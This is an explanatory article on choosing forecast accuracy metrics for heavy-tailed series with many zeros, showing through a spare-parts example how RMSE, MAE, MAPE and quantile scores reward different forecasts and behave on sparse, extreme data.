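# Choosing forecast accuracy metrics for heavy-tailed series with many zeros

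## Forecast errors, heavy tails and excess zeros

A forecast accuracy metric scores a set of forecasts against the actual outcomes with a single number. People use metrics to choose between forecasting methods, tune them and report how well they work. For every metric below, lower is better. The common metrics suit quantities that vary around a typical level, such as a city's daily electricity use. Many other quantities are zero most of the time and occasionally very large. Examples are demand for a particular aircraft part, deaths in an armed conflict, weekly cases of a rare disease and failed requests to a server. On series like these, the common metrics can rank a useless forecast first, change greatly because of a single observation or be undefined.

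### Point forecasts and predictive distributions

A point forecast is a single number that predicts an uncertain outcome, such as seven units next month. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome. A point forecast in effect summarizes a predictive distribution, even if the forecaster never wrote the distribution down. The summary could be the mean, the median or another quantile. The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median, or 50% quantile, splits the probability in half, and other quantiles split it in other proportions. For example, the 90% quantile is the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with a probability of at least 90%.

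The mean and the median coincide for a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution such as the normal, but they differ widely in the running example, the monthly demand for a spare part. Demand is zero with probability 0.6. Otherwise it follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed) with median 10 and log standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the positive demands lie between 3.7 and 27.

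- **Mean: 6.6.** A lognormal variable with log mean μ and log standard deviation σ has mean exp(μ + σ²/2), which here is 10 × e^0.5 = 16.5. Demand is positive only 40% of the time, and 0.4 × 16.5 = 6.6.
- **Median: 0.** More than half of the probability sits at zero. Every quantile up to the 60% level is zero too.
- **90% quantile: 19.6.** The outcomes above it must have probability 0.1, a quarter of the 0.4 that belongs to positive demand. It is therefore the 75% quantile of the lognormal part, 10 × e^0.674.

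So 6.6, 0 and 19.6 are all correct answers to what to expect next month, and which one scores best depends on the metric. Demand in the example is also lopsided, as it is in the real series. Only one month in ten has demand above 19.6, but those months account for 63% of all demand in the long run. Demand exceeds 100 about once in 235 months, or once in twenty years, so a two-year test will usually miss it.

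### Five common metrics

Write yₜ for the outcome in period t and fₜ for its forecast. The forecast error is eₜ = yₜ − fₜ, which is positive when the forecast was too low. Over n periods, the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ eₜ² )

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |eₜ| / |yₜ|

RMSE and MAE carry the units of the data, so an RMSE in litres says nothing about one in aircraft parts. MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by the outcome. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different divisor, the average error of the naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast simply repeats the last observed value. If the training data are x₁ to xₘ, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and its squared counterpart, the root mean squared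 scaled error (RMSSE), are:

MASE = MAE / A, where A = (1/(m−1)) Σ |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|

RMSSE = RMSE / √B, where B = (1/(m−1)) Σ (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)²

Both sums run from t = 2 to m. Here are five test periods with no zeros among the outcomes:

| Period | Outcome | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error | Absolute error as % of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
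| 3 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 50 |
| Sum | | | | 28 | 424 | 115 |

The MAE is 28/5 = 5.6. The RMSE is √(424/5) = 9.2. The MAPE is 115/5 = 23%. For the two scaled metrics, suppose the training data were 10, 14, 12, 18 and 14. The naive forecast missed by 4, 2, 6 and 4, so A = 16/4 = 4 and B = 72/4 = 18. The MASE is therefore 5.6/4 = 1.4 and the RMSSE is 9.2/√18 = 2.17. A MASE of 1.4 means the average absolute error in the test was 1.4 times the naive forecast's average absolute error in training.

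Period 5 accounts for 71% of the total absolute error and 94% of the total squared error, even though its outcome is only about three times the average of the other four. That difference is mild for the series considered here.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values shrinks so slowly that a few observations dominate sums and averages. By contrast, a normal variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean about once in 740 draws, and more than six about once in a billion.

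The standard model of a heavy tail is a power law. For large x,

P(Y > x) ≈ c · x^(−α)

where c is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α: with α = 1 an outcome twice as large is half as likely, and with α = 3 it is an eighth as likely. The smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail. The Pareto distribution follows the power law exactly from its smallest value θ upwards, with P(Y > x) = (θ/x)^α.

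The exponent determines which moments exist. The moment of order r is the expected value of Y^r; the first moment is the mean, and the variance needs the second. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) supplies the identity that links moments to tails. For an outcome that is never negative,

E[Y^r] = ∫ r · x^(r−1) · P(Y > x) dx

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Put the power law in, and for large x the integrand behaves like x^(r−1−α). The area under that curve is finite only if r is smaller than α, so all moments of order α and above are infinite. With α at or below 1 the outcome has no finite mean. With α above 1 but no higher than 2 it has a finite mean and an infinite variance. Only above 2 do both exist.

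The average of finitely many numbers is finite, so no dataset has an infinite mean. When the underlying distribution has one, the sample average does not settle as data accumulate, but drifts and then jumps when a new record value arrives. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend such models against the objection that no real quantity can have an infinite mean because the world holds a finite amount of money (and, one could add, of people). They accept that the amount is finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that capping the distribution to make its mean finite may give results that depend on the cap.

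The published estimates of α that Chen and Wang collect are low, ranging from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. Estimates for casualties in major earthquakes and pandemics are below 1, and infinite-mean power laws also fit the sizes of wars. These figures deserve some caution because an estimate of α rests on very few observations. The classic method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest values in the sample, roughly the top 1% to 5%. A spare part with 84 months of history and 90% zeros has about eight positive values, which is too few to estimate a tail exponent.

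The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed in a weaker sense. Its tail eventually falls faster than that of any Pareto distribution, and all its moments are finite, so averages settle with enough data. *Economic Networks* still classes it as heavy-tailed because the expected value of e^(tY) is infinite for every positive t, which is the book's formal definition.

Lognormal and power-law distributions can be hard to tell apart in data. One can write the lognormal density as a power law whose exponent rises slowly with x. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009), a paper about the distribution of city sizes, shows that this apparent exponent rises by ln λ / (2σ²) between X and λX. For the running example, where σ = 1, it rises by 2.3 over a hundredfold range, which a large sample would reveal. With σ = 3 it rises by only 0.26, and the density looks like a power law. The running example uses a lognormal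 so that its mean and variance exist (its standard deviation is 15.9), which rules out infinite moments as the cause of any trouble the metrics have with it.

### Where the zeros come from

*What does a zero mean?* (Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes random, structural and false zeros in ecological counts. A random zero means that an event could have occurred but did not, as when a plant grows among insects that feed on it but none happens to reach it. A structural zero follows from how the system works, as when the insect does not eat that plant. A false zero results from faulty observation, such as a survey at the wrong time or a mistake by an inexperienced observer.

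Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025), in *Why do zeroes happen?*, separate zeros that occur naturally in sales data from those caused by stockouts and recording errors. In disease surveillance, *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017) describes how counts stay at zero until health workers know that an outbreak may be under way, because they are not looking for the disease before then.

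False zeros distort an evaluation whatever metric it uses. If customers wanted ten units but the shelf was empty, recorded sales are zero, and a correct demand forecast of ten units is counted as an error of ten. The evaluator has to find and remove such periods before calculating accuracy, as Blasco-Moreno and colleagues also recommend for statistical modelling. Random and structural zeros are genuine outcomes and stay in the data.

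A series is zero-inflated when it has more zeros than a standard distribution fitted to its other values would produce. The usual model mixes two sources. With probability ω the outcome is a structural zero; otherwise it comes from an ordinary count distribution, which produces a zero with some probability p₀ of its own. Then

P(Y = 0) = ω + (1 − ω) · p₀

A Poisson distribution, the simplest model for counts of independent events, gives zero 13.5% of the time when its mean is 2. If half the observations are replaced with structural zeros, the overall mean falls to 1 and the share of zeros rises to 57%. Zero inflation is the excess over the 37% that a plain Poisson distribution with mean 1 would give.

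A series can have many zeros without being zero-inflated. A Poisson variable with mean 0.1, for example, is zero about 90% of the time by chance. In the running example, the lognormal part never produces a zero, so the 60% of months that are zero all come from the other part of the mixture. Whether those zeros are random or structural does not affect an accuracy metric, which depends only on the forecasts and the recorded values.

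### Classifying demand series

Inventory researchers sort demand series by two statistics. The average inter-demand interval (ADI) is the average number of periods from one positive demand to the next. The squared coefficient of variation (CV²) is the variance of the positive demand sizes divided by the square of their mean. Cut-offs at 1.32 and 0.49 give four classes:

| | CV² below 0.49 | CV² above 0.49 |
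|---|---|---|
| ADI below 1.32 | Smooth: demand in most periods, similar sizes | Erratic: demand in most periods, very uneven sizes |
| ADI above 1.32 | Intermittent: many zeros, similar sizes | Lumpy: many zeros, very uneven sizes |

An ADI of 1.32 means that demand occurs in about 76% of periods, and a CV² of 0.49 means that the standard deviation is 70% of the mean. Writers also use "intermittent demand" more loosely for any demand that is zero in many periods, including lumpy demand.

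The scheme comes from *On the categorization of demand patterns* (Syntetos, Boylan and Croston, 2005), which derived its rules by comparing the theoretical mean squared errors of three forecasting methods and tested them on 3,000 series from the car industry. The boundaries are therefore a guide to choosing a method, and a series doesn't change abruptly when it crosses one. *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021) also uses the classes to choose models. It proposes one model for whether demand occurs and another for how large it is, and drops the first for smooth and erratic series, where demand almost always occurs.

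CV² is unreliable when demand sizes have a very heavy tail. If they follow a Pareto distribution, CV² equals 1/(α(α − 2)), which rises above 0.49 when α falls below 2.74. At α = 2 or below, CV² is infinite, and the value computed from a sample mostly reflects how long the series is and whether it includes a very large order.

The running example has an ADI of 2.5 and a CV² of 1.72, which makes it lumpy. Series in real collections vary widely around these values. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) describes several public datasets, and *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) profiles 4,558 spare parts that a logistics contractor stocks.

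| Series | Share of zeros | ADI | CV² | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force spare parts, monthly | 90% | 10.50 | 0.46 | Damato and colleagues |
| Logistics contractor's spare parts, monthly | 70% | 4.04 | 2.46 | Chin and colleagues |
| Running example | 60% | 2.50 | 1.72 | |
| Walmart products, daily | 51% | 2.06 | 0.37 | Damato and colleagues |
| Pasta products, daily | 24% | 1.25 | 0.61 | Damato and colleagues |

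The contractor's parts come closest to the example, with somewhat more zeros and more uneven demand sizes. The class of the Air Force parts can depend on how the series are summarised. The table's medians across the series put the typical part just inside the intermittent class, but Chin and colleagues summarise the same collection with an ADI of 8.65 and a CV² of 0.63, which would make it lumpy.

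The share of zeros also depends on the length of the period. If the months in the running example are independent, the probability of a quarter without demand is 0.6³, or 22%, so the same part looks far less intermittent in quarterly data.

Outside inventory, the benchmark in *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the monitoring company Datadog's own systems, including counts of failed server requests. Some series in the benchmark stay constant for long stretches and then spike.

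## Decide first which number the forecast should report

The metric determines whether a forecaster should report the mean (6.6), the median (0) or the 90% quantile (19.6) for the spare part in the running example. By choosing a metric, the evaluator therefore tells the forecaster which feature of the predictive distribution to report, even if the evaluator doesn't realize it. That feature is called the target functional.

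### The best forecast under each metric

Suppose the forecaster knows the distribution of the outcome Y exactly and has to give a single number f. The best f is the one with the lowest expected score. For squared error, write m for the mean of Y and split the expected score in two:

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (m − f)²

The forecast does not affect the variance. The second term is zero when f = m and positive otherwise, so the mean minimizes expected squared error. The mean also minimizes RMSE and, on a single series, RMSSE, because taking a root or dividing by a constant doesn't change how forecasts rank.

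For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by a small amount δ. The error grows by δ if the outcome is at or below f, and shrinks by δ if the outcome is above it. The expected error therefore changes by about

δ × [P(Y ≤ f) − P(Y > f)]

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to land above the forecast than not, so the best forecast is the median. In the running example the best forecast is zero, because at f = 0 each extra unit adds 0.6 to the expected error and removes only 0.4. The size of the positive demands doesn't affect this result, so the best forecast would still be zero if every order were a thousand times larger.

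The quantile score weights each unit of under-forecast by τ and each unit of over-forecast by 1 − τ. By the same reasoning, raising the forecast f by a small amount δ changes the expected score by δ × [P(Y ≤ f) − τ]. This change is zero when f is the τ quantile, which is 19.6 for τ = 0.9.

MAPE divides each error by the outcome, so the same error counts for more when the outcome is small. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that the best forecast under percentage error is the median of a distribution with density proportional to p(y)/y, where p(y) is the density of the outcome. Dividing by y shifts probability towards small outcomes, which lowers the median. For a lognormal outcome, the new distribution is also lognormal, with its log mean lowered by σ², so the median in the running example falls from 10 to 10 × e^(−1) = 3.7. This result applies only to months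 with demand, because percentage error is undefined when the outcome is zero.

| Metric | Best forecast in general | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (RMSE, RMSSE) | Mean | 6.6 |
| Absolute error (MAE, MASE) | Median | 0 |
| MAPE, non-zero months only | Median of the density proportional to p(y)/y | 3.7 |
| Squared error of log(1 + y) | exp(E[log(1 + Y)]) − 1 | 1.66 |
| 90% quantile score | 90% quantile | 19.6 |

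For the squared error of log(1 + y), the best forecast is the mean on the log scale, converted back to units of demand.

The five forecasts come from identical knowledge, yet each one wins under its own metric and loses under the other four. These are their long-run scores, with the lowest in each column in bold:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE, non-zero months | RMSE of log(1 + y) | 90% quantile score |
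|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2 | **6.6** | 100% | 1.64 | 5.9 |
| 1.66 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 77% | **1.32** | 5.4 |
| 3.7 | 16.1 | 7.5 | **68%** | 1.44 | 4.9 |
| 6.6 | **15.9** | 8.7 | 80% | 1.69 | 4.3 |
| 19.6 | 20.5 | 17.4 | 243% | 2.44 | **3.5** |

Always forecasting zero instead of the mean lowers the MAE by 24% and raises the RMSE by 8%. The mean gives a lower RMSE, but the difference is small because most of the squared error comes from the spread of demand itself, which no constant forecast can reduce.

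Skew alone can make the best forecast differ between metrics, and zeros widen the difference. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots a lognormal series without zeros whose best forecast is about 4.5 under squared error, 2.5 under absolute error and 1 under MAPE. For any lognormal, the best forecast under squared error is e^(1.5σ²) times the best one under MAPE. That ratio is 4.5 when σ = 1 and about 400 when σ = 2.

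### Consistency and elicitability

Write S(f, y) for the score of forecast f when the outcome is y. A metric is consistent for a functional if reporting that functional's value t always gives the lowest expected score:

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(f, Y)] for every forecast f

The inequality must hold for every distribution of Y in some broad class. If only the functional's values reach the minimum, the metric is strictly consistent. The term "consistent" comes from the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who in 1985 asked that forecasters receive a "directive", such as to forecast the expected value, and a matching metric. Calling a metric consistent makes sense only if the functional is named, because absolute error, for example, is consistent for the median but not for the mean.

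Gneiting notes that squared error is strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with a finite variance. Heavy-tailed distributions can have infinite variance. Every forecast then has an infinite expected squared error, so the expected score can't be used to distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

Squared error is one of many metrics that are consistent for the mean. Under mild smoothness conditions they all have the form

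S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Mathematicians call these Bregman functions. The score is the vertical gap at y between the curve φ and the straight line that touches it at f. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so the score is never negative. To see why the mean wins, subtract the expected score of the mean m from that of any other forecast f. What remains is φ(m) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(m − f), which is the same kind of gap and so cannot be negative either.

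Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error, (y − f)². Setting φ(y) = y log y gives y log(y/f) − y + f, which grows much more slowly than squared error for very large outcomes. This second loss equals f when the outcome is zero, so it works on series with zeros as long as the forecasts are positive. An evaluator who wants forecasts of the mean can therefore use a metric other than RMSE. However, squared error and its constant multiples are the only members of the family that depend on the error y − f alone.

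For the τ quantile the general form is

S(f, y) = (1(f ≥ y) − τ) × (g(f) − g(y))

where 1(f ≥ y) equals 1 if the forecast is at least as large as the outcome and 0 if it isn't, and g is a function that never decreases. With g(y) = y this is the quantile score, and with τ = 0.5 as well it is half the absolute error. The choice of g doesn't affect which forecast is best. Taking absolute errors of log(1 + y) therefore leaves the best forecast in the running example at zero. The 1.66 in the table appears only because that metric squares the errors on the log scale.

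Gneiting proves that multiplying a metric by a weight w(y), which depends on the outcome, changes the best forecast to the same functional of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to w(y)p(y). MAPE, for example, is absolute error with weight 1/y. If an evaluator emphasises busy months by weighting each squared error by that month's demand, the best forecast becomes E[Y²]/E[Y]. In the running example this is 44.8, a level that demand exceeds about once in three years.

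A functional is elicitable if at least one metric is strictly consistent for it. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile, is not. In the running example, average demand in the highest tenth of months is 41.4 units. This number is useful for planning for bad months, but no metric makes this average the best single forecast for distributions in general. Mixing distributions can reveal that a functional is not elicitable. If two distributions share a value of an elicitable functional, any mixture of them must share it too. The variance fails this test because an outcome certain to be 0 and one certain to be 10 both have variance zero, while a coin flip between them has variance 25.

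Rainfall, which is also often zero and occasionally extreme, shows what can happen when people adopt a metric without working out which forecast scores best. Meteorologists widely use SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) to verify rainfall forecasts, including those from machine-learning models. SEEPS is "equitable", meaning that all constant forecasts get the same expected score when outcomes follow the local climate. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) derived the forecasts that minimize scores of this kind. For a single rainfall threshold, the best strategy is to forecast rain above the threshold whenever its probability exceeds its usual local frequency. A 5% chance of heavy rain is therefore enough to forecast it at a desert station where it falls on 2% of days, but not at a station where it falls on 20% of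 days. Taggart and Loveday show that SEEPS can consequently favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the predictive distributions are identical.

### A well-informed forecaster who loses

Gneiting also ran a simulation to show how badly a mismatch can distort a ranking. The quantity to forecast is a volatile daily asset value, Yₜ = Zₜ², where Zₜ is normal with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

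σₜ² = 0.20 Zₜ₋₁² + 0.75 σₜ₋₁² + 0.05

A large movement today raises the variance tomorrow, and the effect then fades. The long-run average value is 1. Three forecasters predict one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and reports the true conditional mean, σₜ². The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05, both without using any data.

The table gives their average scores over 100,000 forecasts. Percentage error is a ratio here, so 1 means 100%. Relative error divides by the forecast instead of the outcome. The last row is for a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows everything the statistician knows, and also knows the metric and reports the best number for it.

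| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both the optimist and the pessimist only on squared error. The pessimist beats her on absolute and percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error.

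The statistician does poorly on absolute error because the distribution is skewed. A squared normal variable is usually small and occasionally large, so the outcome falls below its conditional mean on 68% of days. The best forecast for absolute error is the conditional median, 0.455σₜ². She reports the mean, which is more than twice as high, and her average absolute error is 0.97. Always forecasting zero would give an average error equal to the average asset value, which is 1, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 lowers that slightly, to 0.96. The pessimist therefore beats her without any skill. Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician but reports the median, and his average error is 0.86.

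The percentage errors are enormous because the asset value is often extremely close to zero. The expected value of 1/Y is infinite here, so every positive forecast has an infinite expected percentage error, and the averages in the table depend on the few smallest outcomes in the sample. With outcomes that small, the score is almost proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and so is the optimist's score, to within rounding. Lower forecasts therefore score better, and Mr. Bayes scores 1.00 by submitting 0.0000000001 every day.

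The series contains no exact zeros and the sample is very large, so neither zeros nor bad luck can explain the ranking.

### Which metrics people use

Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that summarized forecast performance with an average score, 85% used squared error, 25% absolute error and 8% percentage error. In a business survey published in 1982, 9% of respondents used percentage error and 27% squared error. In three business surveys published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% used percentage error and at most 10% used squared error. The review *Operational Research* (2023) still describes MAPE as very popular in practice and MASE as popular in academia.

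Many papers apply several metrics to the same forecasts. In the two specialist forecasting journals, 57 papers made 87 uses of the various metric types. More recently, *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) takes the median of each predictive distribution as the point forecast and scores it by both MAE and RMSE, on the grounds that they capture complementary aspects of performance. The median is the right forecast for the MAE. For the RMSE, the decomposition above adds a penalty of (m − f)², the squared distance between the mean and the median. A skewed predictive distribution incurs this penalty even if it is correct.

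That penalty is easy to avoid when a model produces a whole distribution. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which predicts the waiting times between events, draws a sample from each predictive distribution, then reports the sample median for the MAE and the sample mean for the mean squared error.

### Does the choice change the ranking in practice?

Some forecasters doubt that any of this matters outside constructed examples. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) argued that people use a single forecast for so many purposes that matching the metric to the use is impractical, and that there was little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas and co-authors, 2021) tested the second point in a large empirical study. It examined whether the ranking of forecasting methods changes significantly with the metric,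 and whether fitting a model with one metric and judging it with another worsens its performance. The methods' average ranks showed "only small discrepancies" between metrics, especially between metrics of the same type, such as two percentage metrics or two scaled ones. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) repeats the finding as general advice, stating that most metrics agree on the best model once the sample is large enough.

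Stephan Kolassa took the opposite view in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) restates the argument with a gamma distribution (a moderately lopsided distribution of positive values) whose mean is 2. The best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under MAPE. A forecaster who knew this distribution perfectly and reported 2 would rank behind one who reported 0.693 under MAPE, and more data would not change that order.

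The same paper shows that the best forecasts for separate series may not add up to the best forecast for their total. For two such series that are uncorrelated, the best forecast for the sum under squared error is 4, which equals 2 + 2. Under MAPE it is 2.674, almost twice the sum of the separate best forecasts. In general, only means add up across series. The effect is stark for series that are mostly zero. If a warehouse stocks two independent parts like the one in the running example, the best forecast under absolute error is 0 for each part but about 5.6 for their combined demand.

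The empirical finding doesn't contradict these mathematical results. Metrics agree when the mean and median nearly coincide, as they do for symmetric distributions, or when one method is so much better informed than the rest that its choice of functional hardly matters. They can also agree when all the methods report the same functional. Many business and economic series fit one of these descriptions. The Koutsandreas result is good evidence about typical comparisons, but the published summary gives no separate figures for series with many zeros, so it doesn't show whether the metrics agree on them. The claim about sample size also needs qualifying. A large sample removes noise from a ranking, but the metrics still disagreed in the simulation above, which had 100,000 forecasts.

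Evidence from retail sales bears more directly on series with zeros. The M5 competition, as *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes, focused on series that display intermittency. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) ranked the same forecasting methods on the complete dataset with different metrics and measured how similar the rankings were, with 1 for identical ones:

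| Pair of metrics | Best forecast on a single series | Similarity of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MASE and RMSSE | Median and mean | 0.94 |
| MAE and MASE | Median for both | 0.68 |
| MAE and RMSSE | Median and mean | 0.63 |

The 0.94 supports the sceptics, because the two metrics were this similar even though they have different best forecasts and the data contain many zeros. The 0.68 is more surprising, because MASE is MAE divided by a constant, so the two always rank methods the same way on any one series. They can rank methods differently overall only because the constant varies between series, which changes how much each series counts. In this comparison, the weighting of the series therefore mattered more than the choice between absolute and squared errors. According to the paper, the similarities are less reliable for metrics that are themselves unstable.

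We would also expect high agreement in a competition like M5, because entrants knew beforehand that they would be scored with a squared-error metric and so had little reason to submit medians. If every method estimates means, MASE and RMSSE can rank them alike but still disagree sharply about a method that estimates medians, which on such data can all be zero.

Two accuracy metrics can be strongly correlated and still rank the top methods differently. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) report a correlation of about 0.90 in the M4 competition between MASE and sMAPE, a variant of MAPE that divides by the average of forecast and outcome. The two could still produce different rankings, and the organizers combined them to determine the final ranking.

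Kolassa's case is stronger for series that are lopsided and mostly zero. The running example's five best forecasts range from 0 to 19.6, and the differences between them are much larger than the improvements that usually separate good forecasting methods. The sceptics' point about multiple uses is fair, but it supports giving each user a suitable number rather than giving everybody the same one.

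### Announce the metric or name the functional

Gneiting offers two remedies. The evaluator can announce the metric before anyone makes a forecast, so forecasters can work out the best number to report. Or the evaluator can name an elicitable functional, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and score the forecasts with a metric that is consistent for it. If the evaluator just asks for "a forecast" and chooses the metric later, some forecasters will report means and others medians or quantiles, and the ranking will partly reflect who happened to guess the metric.

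Announcing the metric makes the contest fair, but the winning forecasts may still be useless. Mr. Bayes, for example, knew the metric when he forecast 0.0000000001. A spare-parts planner who announces MAE for a part like the one in the running example should expect every competent forecaster to submit zeros. Naming the functional first makes the evaluator think about how the forecast will be used. Rostami-Tabar recommends establishing that use, deducing which functional it requires, picking a metric that is consistent for that functional, and only then starting to model. The same metric should guide model fitting, since a model fitted by minimizing squared error learns to forecast means.

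A forecast of one functional can still be judged by several metrics. Forecasting guides often recommend this, and Gneiting agrees, provided all the metrics are consistent for that functional. For the mean, squared error and y log(y/f) − y + f could be used together. RMSE and MAPE don't meet the condition, yet both were among the five measures by which the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census. Gneiting thought this gave the bureau's staff an impossible task, because no single estimate can minimize both. If a competition uses metrics with different functionals, he suggests letting participants submit a separate forecast for each.

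*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the second remedy to forecasts of when an event will happen. Its rankings returned to the expected order once the forecasts reported medians and were scored by absolute error.

For most series with many zeros, the mean or a high quantile is the useful number to forecast. The mean suits any purpose that involves totals, because means add up across months and across parts. Twelve monthly means of 6.6 give an annual budget of 79 units, whereas twelve monthly medians give a budget of zero. A high quantile suits decisions where running short costs more than having some left over, and the ratio of those costs determines which quantile to use. The planner in the running example may well need both the mean of 6.6 for the budget, scored with squared error, and the 90% quantile of 19.6 for stock levels, scored with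 the 90% quantile score.

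## Using squared error when outcomes are heavy-tailed

Squared error is the natural metric for anyone who wants to forecast the mean, such as the planner who budgets 6.6 units a month. But squaring makes the score depend mostly on the largest outcomes, and a test sample from a heavy-tailed series contains very few of them.

### One outcome can decide the ranking

Suppose a test sample has 100 outcomes, of which 99 are 10 and one is 1,000. One method always forecasts 10 and another always forecasts 20.

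| Forecast | Squared error for each outcome of 10 | Squared error for the outcome of 1,000 | Total | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 980,100 | 980,100 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 960,400 | 970,300 | 98.5 |

Suppose a series has 99 outcomes of 10 and one of 1,000. Forecasting 20 every period gives a lower total squared error than forecasting 10, even though 10 is exactly right in 99 periods. Compared with the forecast of 10, the forecast of 20 increases the total by 100 in each of those periods, or 9,900 altogether, but reduces it by 19,700 in the period with the large outcome. If that outcome had been 500, the forecast of 10 would have had the lower total.

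For a user who wants the mean, this ranking is correct. The sample mean is 19.9, and the outcomes total 1,990 units. A budget of 20 per period covers that total, while a budget of 10 falls 990 units short. The large outcome makes up half of the total, so dismissing it would be a mistake. A user who cares about a typical period wants the median and should not use RMSE.

Even when the mean is the right target, 100 outcomes may be too few to estimate the score. If 1% of outcomes are 1,000 and the rest are 10, the true mean is 19.9, but 37% of such samples contain no large outcome. In those samples, a forecast of 10 has an RMSE of zero and beats a forecast of 20. If only 0.1% of outcomes are 1,000, the true mean is 11 and the forecast of 10 is better, but about one sample in ten contains a large outcome, which makes 20 score better. A sample with a single large outcome is therefore not enough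 to tell whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%. Larger samples are more reliable. At a rate of 1%, the forecast of 20 scores better in about 93% of samples of 1,000.

### How heavy a tail RMSE tolerates

For a fixed forecast, the squared error of a very large outcome is close to the square of the outcome. Squaring halves the tail exponent α, because P(Y² > x) = P(Y > √x), which falls as x^(−α/2). The expected squared error is therefore finite only if α is above 2. The usual standard error of the mean squared error requires the squared errors to have finite variance, which means α must be above 4.

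When α is between 2 and 4, the sample mean squared error approaches its true value, but slowly. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) proves a limit theorem which implies that the typical estimation error shrinks as n^(2/α − 1) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes eight times as much data at α = 3 and 32 times as much at α = 2.5, compared with the usual four times.

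With α below 2 there is no finite value to approach. By the same theorem, the square root of the summed squares grows roughly as n^(1/α). RMSE divides that by √n, so it grows roughly as

n^(1/α − 1/2)

When the tail index α is 1.5, 100 times as much data makes the RMSE about 2.2 times larger (100^(1/6) ≈ 2.15). At α = 0.7, near the published estimates for cyber losses, the same increase in data makes it about 72 times larger. The forecast is no worse in either case. RMSEs from test periods of different lengths are therefore not comparable on such series, and a team that recalculates RMSE as its history grows could mistake the increase for a deteriorating model.

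Even when the moments are finite, the estimated mean squared error can be too imprecise to use. The running example has finite moments of every order, but the squared error of the forecast 6.6 has a mean of 252 and a standard deviation of about 3,300. It would take about 17,000 months of data, or more than 1,400 years, to estimate that mean with a standard error of 10%.

### Comparing two forecasts is easier than scoring one

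Choosing between forecasts requires only the difference between their scores. For two fixed forecasts f₁ and f₂,

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂)

Subtracting one forecast's squared error from another's cancels the y² terms, so the difference is linear in the outcome y. The expected difference therefore exists whenever the mean of y does, which requires a tail index α above 1. Its usual standard error requires α above 2. Both thresholds are half those for the mean squared error itself.

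In the running example, forecasting 6.6 instead of 0 lowers the expected squared error by 43.5, and the monthly difference has a standard deviation of 209. It takes about 93 months, or nearly eight years, for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. This is still far fewer than the 1,400 months needed to estimate the score itself.

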